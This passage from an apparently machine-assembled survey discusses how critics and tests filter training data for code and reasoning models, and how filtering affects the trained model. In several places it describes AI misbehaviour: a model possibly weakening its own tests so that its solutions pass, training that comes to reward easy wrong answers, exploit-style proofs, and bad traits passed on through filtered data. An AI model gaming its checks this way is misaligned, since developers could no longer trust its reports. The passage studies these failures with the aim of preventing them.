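Running the original program and the repair on the same inputs can help even without known answers. If their outputs match on many varied inputs, the critic's objection is probably unfounded. If their outputs differ on an input and the task has only one correct answer, at least one program is wrong. A person can then decide which output, if either, is right for that input, which is usually easier than judging the whole program.

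### Counterexamples and alternative solutions

A counterexample is an input on which a program gives a wrong output. Running the program shows the output, but someone still has to establish that it is wrong. A task described in ordinary language has no equivalent of the proof checker that AlphaVerus uses to test its exploits.

Sometimes a program can check an output without being given the correct answer. In the Codeforces problem about pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, it can compute each pair's common divisors and reject (3, 6). *HarnessLLM* has models write programs that generate inputs and check the outputs this way. But the checking program is itself a specification and may be wrong. If it checks only that the numbers are not both even, as GPT-5.3-Codex's formal specification did, it will accept (3, 6).

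Zhang and colleagues counted a passing software repair in SWE-Gym as wrong only if it met two conditions. Both critics had to judge it incorrect, and a script had to give the same result on the old code and the reference repair but a different result on the repair being checked. Such a script shows that the repair changed something it should have left alone. The method misses repairs that leave part of the original fault in place, because a script that exposes the remaining fault gives different results on the old code and the reference repair.

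The researchers also used runnable evidence to find overly strict tests. The two critics examined each condition in the tests, and either could flag one that might reject a correct repair. Each critic's coding agent then wrote an alternative repair that followed the description but differed from the reference in the suspicious detail. The researchers counted the test as too strict if the tests rejected the alternative and the critic whose agent wrote it considered it reasonable. When the critics disagreed, they reviewed each other's evidence, which cleared 171 of the 374 tasks reviewed this way.

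Running the alternative repair proves that the tests reject it, but people must still judge whether it is correct. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the critics' verdicts, and they disputed a noticeable share of the verdicts. Both agreed that the requirement was missing from the task and its code for 33 of 45 flagged conditions. For 15 repairs that the method had counted as wrong, one researcher agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

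A difference from the reference solution can also be harmless. Rajan checked 873 recorded attempts from a published training set that had all passed their tests. In 169 of them (19.4%), the model's repair and the reference gave different results on a case that the task described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of these repairs wrong, 18 unclear, and 91 harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output differed. The critic helped by interpreting differences that a script could only detect, but no person checked its verdicts.

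A supposed counterexample to a test suite may be a correct solution if the model that wrote it had not seen the reference. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong repairs without showing it the reference, 28 of the 91 repairs that passed the tests were the reference repair.

A critic's prediction of what a test will do is a poor substitute for running the test. In Rajan's study, a critic judged whether newly written tests would accept the reference repair and reject a particular wrong one. It said they would in 61 cases, and running the tests showed that it was wrong in 30 of them. The critic also reported that the new tests had fixed seven tasks, but they had fixed only one.

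### Which method catches which fault

The last table compares tests, critics that only read, and critics that supply runnable evidence. "Wrong intent" means an output or specification does something other than what the task's author wanted, and "poor design" means a program gives correct outputs but is slow or hard to maintain. Entries without a source are inferences from what each method can observe.

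| Fault | Tests | Critic that only reads | Critic with runnable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed edge case | Only if a test includes the case. Zhang found wrong programs that passed MBPP's few tests. | Sometimes. Crupi and colleagues traced 37% of sampled false acceptances to faulty behaviour that the critic overlooked. | Yes, if it finds the right input, as Zhang and colleagues did for SWE-Gym repairs. |
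| Wrong intent | Only if the expected outputs reflect the author's intent. He and colleagues take theirs from human solutions. | Sometimes. Agarwal and colleagues' results show GPT-5.3-Codex accepting 25.7% of faulty specifications. | Partly. Rajan detected differences by running code but needed a critic to decide which were faults. |
| Over-strict check | No. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual check runs only the reference repair, which passes. | Often. Engineers confirmed 249 of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's filter flagged for various faults, but the number it missed is unknown. | Yes, if it writes a correct alternative that the check rejects, as in Zhang and colleagues' audit. |
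| Poor design | Only effects that a test can measure, such as the slow programs that Ye and colleagues target. | Possibly, but with unknown accuracy. | It can demonstrate slowness, but not that code is hard to maintain. |
| Unexecutable task | Yes. Reflection AI used scripts to remove tasks that would not run. | Sometimes, if the text reveals that a file or program is missing. | Yes, because the failed run is the evidence. |

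## What critic filtering does to the trained model

A cleaner dataset doesn't always produce a better model, because filtering removes useful items along with flawed ones, and models can learn from some of the flawed items too. To measure the effect, researchers train copies of one model on differently filtered data and compare their scores.

### Critic scores compared with generated tests

*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters on a collection of five million programming questions and solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote the solutions and ten tests for each. The same model then acted as the critic and gave each solution up to 5 points for meeting the requirements, for correct logic and for handling edge cases.

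The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four sets of 500,000 examples. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use more tests than the original benchmarks.

| Examples chosen | Tests passed | Average critic score | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.4% | 4.42 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed every test | 0% | 4.22 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
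| Passed every test | 100% | 4.53 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
| Full marks from the critic | 77.4% | 5.0 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

Training on the examples with full marks from the critic gave the best result in all four columns, while training on those that passed the tests was barely better than training on randomly chosen ones. But the differences are small. On HumanEval, the critic's lead over the tests is 1.7 points, or about three of the 164 problems, which is less than the sampling error of about 2.9 points for a single score near 83%. The four columns also amount to only two independent results, because each "plus" version reuses the same problems. The paper gives one result for each training set, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

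Ahmad and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the variety of the questions it keeps. Their test filter discards a question when its solution fails, so it loses unusual questions whose correct solutions are hard to run. The critic can keep these questions because it only reads the code. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how varied the four sets were.

Faulty tests could also explain the result. The critic gave solutions that failed every test an average of 4.22 out of 5, only slightly less than the 4.53 it gave those that passed every test. Either the tests rejected many correct solutions or the critic approved many wrong ones, and telling which would require human labels. The same model wrote the solutions, wrote the tests and acted as the critic, so a misreading of a question could affect all three. The experiment therefore compares two uses of the same model's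 judgement and doesn't show that critics are better than reliable tests.

### Whether removing wrong answers helps

Other experiments found little benefit from filtering answers for correctness. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) collected 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 in each of three subjects. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was correct and drew 31,600 of those it accepted. For comparison, they also used 31,600 answers drawn at random and the full set. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

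| Subject of the training data | Random half | Accepted by GPT-4o-mini | All 63,200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| Mathematics | 41.6 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Science | 36.5 | 35.6 | 38.3 |

The critic did slightly better than random choice for programming and worse for the other two subjects. Only the difference for mathematics is more than twice its standard error. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, the model trained on the critic's set scored 61.4 and the model trained on the random set scored 64.8. Training on all the answers gave better results than training on the critic's set in every subject. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final procedure.

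The study tested one weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini may have rejected correct answers that it couldn't follow, but the study doesn't report the critic's error rates. There may also have been few wrong answers to remove, since DeepSeek-R1 probably answered most of the questions correctly.

Filtering by model-written tests did no better. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each Python solution, and the researchers compared 16,000 examples filtered this way with 16,000 random ones. Training on the filtered set gave lower scores on all three programming benchmarks, including 36.0 against 38.5 on LiveCodeBench.

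A filter that hurts a small model may still help a larger one. For an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, the team had checked answers against references and run tests on code. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 when trained on the checked data, compared with 45.0 on unchecked data. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with the checked data, averaging 64.5 compared with 62.1. The study doesn't explain why the results differed.

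Training data can be useful even if every answer in it is wrong. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and solutions for competition problems. They sorted the solutions using the problems' own tests.

| Solutions used | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
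| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The model trained on incorrect solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1 failed more often on difficult problems, so the incorrect solutions came from harder problems on average, and the result doesn't show that errors themselves improve training. The model could apparently learn useful methods from failed attempts at hard problems, perhaps because much of the reasoning was sound even when the final program was wrong. Separating the effects of difficulty and correctness would have required comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems.

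### Losing hard and unusual items

A filter on answers changes the mix of questions even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. A perfect filter keeps 450 easy items and 100 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 18%. If a critic instead rejects 10% of the correct easy answers and 40% of the correct hard ones, it keeps 405 correct easy answers and 60 correct hard ones, and the hard share of correct answers falls to 13%.

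An early filter for Llama 3's programming data lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed a disproportionate number of examples with difficult prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each response one point for correct code and one for good style, and that Meta kept only responses with both points. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until the critic accepted them, and reports that this gave the best results. The paper gives no scores from before and after these revisions.

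Repairing a response keeps the hard question in the data, but a flawed answer may eventually pass the critic, as with retried Lean translations. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to know the critic's false acceptance rate on hard items, because an average over all items could hide a high rate on the hard ones.

Some useful items are hard to check. Mathematical proofs have no final number to compare with a reference, so Guha and colleagues tried removing questions that asked for them. The average score fell from 41.9 to 39.4. The largest drop was in programming, from 21.8 to 15.2, although these results varied a lot and science scores rose.

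A checker can also discard good answers because of how they are written. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers kept mathematics answers that matched a known reference, as judged by either a language model or a rule-based toolkit called Math-Verify. Filtering with the language model left 114,000 examples, and filtering with Math-Verify left 83,000. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model trained on the language model's set scored 89.0%, and the one trained on Math-Verify's set scored 82.2%. On AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, the scores were 44.0% and 22.7%. Math-Verify may have rejected correct answers in unusual formats, although the difference in dataset size could also have contributed. The language model was the better filter here, but it had a reference answer to work from.

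Models can also help developers find hard questions. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of programming questions and kept the hardest, which raised the average score from 39.7 with random selection to 43.0. For mathematics, keeping the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest answers raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9. These gains are much larger than any from GPT-4o-mini's correctness verdicts. However, the gain from harder programming questions came from the mathematics and science benchmarks, while the average on programming benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6 to 27.7.

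Filtering by difficulty doesn't always help. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, found that it lowered performance, as did removing very short examples. The researchers attributed both drops to reduced variety in the answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

### Purity against quantity

A stricter filter usually gives purer data but less of it. Experiments that hold the number of examples constant, such as the four-way comparison in *OpenCodeInstruct*, only partly reflect this loss of data, because the developer needs a larger pool to get the same number of examples after filtering.

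In the same paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 87.8 on HumanEval and 86.8 on MBPP when trained on all five million examples, 4.9 and 5.8 points more than when trained on 500,000 chosen at random. Choosing the 500,000 by critic score rather than at random added only 1.9 and 1.3 points. The larger set also meant more training, so its gain may not come entirely from variety. Still, a developer who already had the five million examples would have got higher scores by using them all than by keeping only 500,000 with full marks.

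Critics look more useful when the original data is poor and the model needs only a small amount of it. *AlpaGasus* trained a model on about 2,000 examples that the critic had rated most helpful. On all four sets of test instructions, this model did better than models trained on random subsets, and on three of the four it also beat a model trained on the full 52,000 examples. When *AlpaGasus* filtered a better dataset, with answers written by GPT-4, a quarter of the examples gave results comparable to the full set, so the filter saved training time but did not clearly improve the model.

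In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance changes as a dataset grows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from two mathematics benchmarks and a science benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3 rated the answers on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. The researchers ranked the answers by total score and fine-tuned the older Llama-2-7B-Chat on the best 10%, then the best 20%, and so on. They repeated this with subsets chosen at random and subsets chosen by a small classifier trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings.

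Both filters mostly did better than random choice, though random subsets sometimes did as well at middle sizes. As the sets grew, performance rose, fell and then rose again. Li and colleagues suggest that the first examples help because they are good, and that the worse ones added next lower performance until the amount of data makes up for its lower quality. The classifier was about as useful as DeepSeek-V3, but it had learned from DeepSeek-V3's ratings and could have copied its mistakes, so their similar results don't show that either judged the answers correctly.

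Developers can also repeat filtered data to make up for its smaller quantity. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares ways of choosing German text for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Its models had 350 million parameters and were trained on 200 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average score of 5.92 out of 10 to a model trained on a small, high-quality selection repeated 7.2 times, and 5.45 to a model trained on random text once. Two other critics also ranked the first model higher. However, repetition can't restore the kinds of question that the filter removed, and it repeats any remaining flaws.

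Filtering can help much more when flaws are common and easy to define. *Less Is More* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cleaned training data for models that write software tests, using rules and a model that predicts test coverage. It classed 43.5% of one dataset as noise, including broken code and tests that never called the function they were meant to check. Removing this noise increased branch coverage, the share of alternative paths through a program that the generated tests run, by an average of 67% relative to the original results. No critic had to judge whether a solution was right, and the filter also removed some features that are not errors, such as programming annotations. The result is therefore weak evidence about critics, but it shows that data quality can matter a great deal.

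### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Results from supervised fine-tuning may not apply to reinforcement learning, which the OpenThoughts study did not cover. A flawed fine-tuning example shows the model one wrong answer, while a flawed reinforcement learning task can reward new wrong answers on every attempt. If a task comes up ten times in training and the model makes 16 attempts each time, one faulty scorer produces 160 unreliable rewards.

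A simple calculation shows which faults are most harmful. Suppose that a model answers a task correctly with probability c. The scorer gives a reward of 1 to a share t of its correct answers and a share f of its incorrect ones, and otherwise gives 0. The average reward is

ct + (1 − c)f = f + (t − f)c

If t is greater than f, the model can earn more by answering correctly more often. If t and f are equal, correctness makes no difference. If t is less than f, training pushes the model away from correct answers.

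- A sound task with a perfect scorer has t = 1 and f = 0, so only correct answers earn a reward.
- A software task whose tests require a function name that the description never mentions can have t and f both close to 0. The model learns almost nothing from the task and wastes its attempts.
- A specification that accepts every program has t = f = 1, which also gives the model no reason to prefer a correct one.
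- A task with a wrong reference answer has t = 0 and f greater than 0. The binary-search test that counts positions from one is an example.

This calculation assumes f stays constant, but a model can learn which incorrect answers earn a reward. Suppose a scorer rewards every correct answer and only one rare kind of wrong answer. At first f is close to 0 and the task looks nearly sound. If that wrong answer is easier to produce than a correct one, the model may give it more often as training continues, which raises f. A critic that checks the task before training can therefore miss a fault that matters only once the model finds it.

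Weak specifications could produce many such rewards, since two-thirds of the programs that passed Agrawal's weakened Verus specifications failed the intended ones.

Developers can reduce these errors by removing tasks that their scorer can't handle. *Vero* (2026), a training procedure for models that reason about images, removes answers that its scoring programs can't check reliably. These include open-ended descriptions with no single right wording and answers to questions on which human annotators contradicted each other. This avoids some wrong rewards but gives the model less practice on open-ended work.

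### How good a filter must be

The theorem in *Beyond Model Collapse* appears to require very little of a filter. The share of wrong labels before filtering only has to be below m / (1 + m), where m is the odds multiplier. Random selection has m = 1, so the limit is 50%. GPT-4-turbo's multiplier for Java functions was about 1.4, which gives a limit of 59%. GPT-5.3-Codex's multiplier for Verus specifications was 3.6, which gives 78%. These tasks are more complicated than the theorem's two-class problem, so the figures only illustrate how the limit changes with m. Feng and colleagues also trained models to compute properties of matrices and to summarise news, and found that imperfect filters could prevent the loss of quality that comes from training on unfiltered model outputs.

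The theorem also helps explain why filtering DeepSeek-R1's answers brought little benefit. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, the idealised model learns the task perfectly without a filter. Real datasets are finite, so cleaner data can still help, but the possible gain is smaller when most answers are already right.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption about how errors are distributed. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a model that misunderstands a convention will make the same mistake on every question that uses it. Suppose such questions make up 5% of a dataset and the writing model gets most of them wrong. A model trained on the data would learn the mistake, even though well under half of all the answers are wrong. A critic with the same misunderstanding makes the problem worse, because it accepts the wrong answers and rejects the right ones. Its multiplier for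 these questions is below 1, even if its average multiplier is high.

Meta's experience also suggests that a model needs information from outside its own judgement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) on programming data it had written itself did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code and its tests, and let the model revise solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

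However, the tests were not fully independent, because the model wrote them and could change either the code or the tests when a solution failed. Some solutions may have passed because the model weakened a correct test.

### Repeated rounds of filtering and training

In many systems, the trained model writes the next round of data. In each round, the critic removes most of the flaws it can detect, but the rest remain and can spread, as `assume(false)` did when AlphaVerus ran without its filters.

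False rejections can make undetected flaws more common even if the writing model introduces no new ones. Suppose 80% of the first batch is sound, 16% has flaws the critic usually detects, and 4% has flaws it never detects. The critic accepts 70% of the sound items, 10% of those with detectable flaws, and all of those with undetectable flaws. Assume each new model writes data with the same mix as its training data.

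| Rounds completed | Sound | Detectable flaws | Undetectable flaws | Share of the next batch that the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 87.2% | less than 0.1% | 12.7% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 77.1% | less than 0.1% | 22.9% | 76.9% |

The first round improves the data considerably. After that, undetectable flaws increase faster than detectable ones decrease, because the critic keeps rejecting 30% of the sound items. By the fifth round, the data is worse than at the start. A developer who measured quality by the critic's acceptance rate would still see steady improvement, from 61.6% to 76.9%.

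Real models don't reproduce the mix of their training data exactly, and some may correct errors in it. But the calculation shows why a developer should check each round with fresh human labels or other evidence that the critic's mistakes can't affect. Replacing the critic between rounds would help only if the new one detected some flaws the old one missed.

### Flaws that no single item contains

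A critic that reads one item at a time can't detect a flaw that exists only in the dataset as a whole. If a filter removes most of the hard questions, the remaining items may all be sound, but the dataset is too easy. Developers can find such flaws by comparing the mix of topics and difficulty before and after filtering.

Other patterns are much harder to find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training. Language models asked to examine the data could not reliably detect the trait.

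Researchers found that harmful traits can spread from one model to another through training data, even after a critic has filtered it. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave badly and had it write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and used a language model to remove any that showed signs of bad behaviour. A model trained on the remaining solutions still picked up some of the bad behaviour.

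The effect appeared when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it had the same starting parameters, or closely matching ones. It generally disappeared when they came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why. Let θ be the shared starting parameters, and let the writing model have parameters θ + εv, where εv is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs change when the parameters change. The writing model's outputs then differ from those of the original by about εJv. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the learning model's parameters in the direction JᵀJv, and the part of this movement along v is proportional to

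v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

which is never negative. The learning model therefore moves towards the trait, or at worst not away from it, whatever the training data is about. If the two models start from different parameters, this argument no longer applies.

Better critics may not solve this problem, because each list of numbers is a valid answer to its task and a critic would be wrong to reject it. Writing the data with a model from a different family should reduce the risk, although that model can still pass on visible errors in its text. This precaution isn't possible when a model is trained on its own outputs, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it start out the same.
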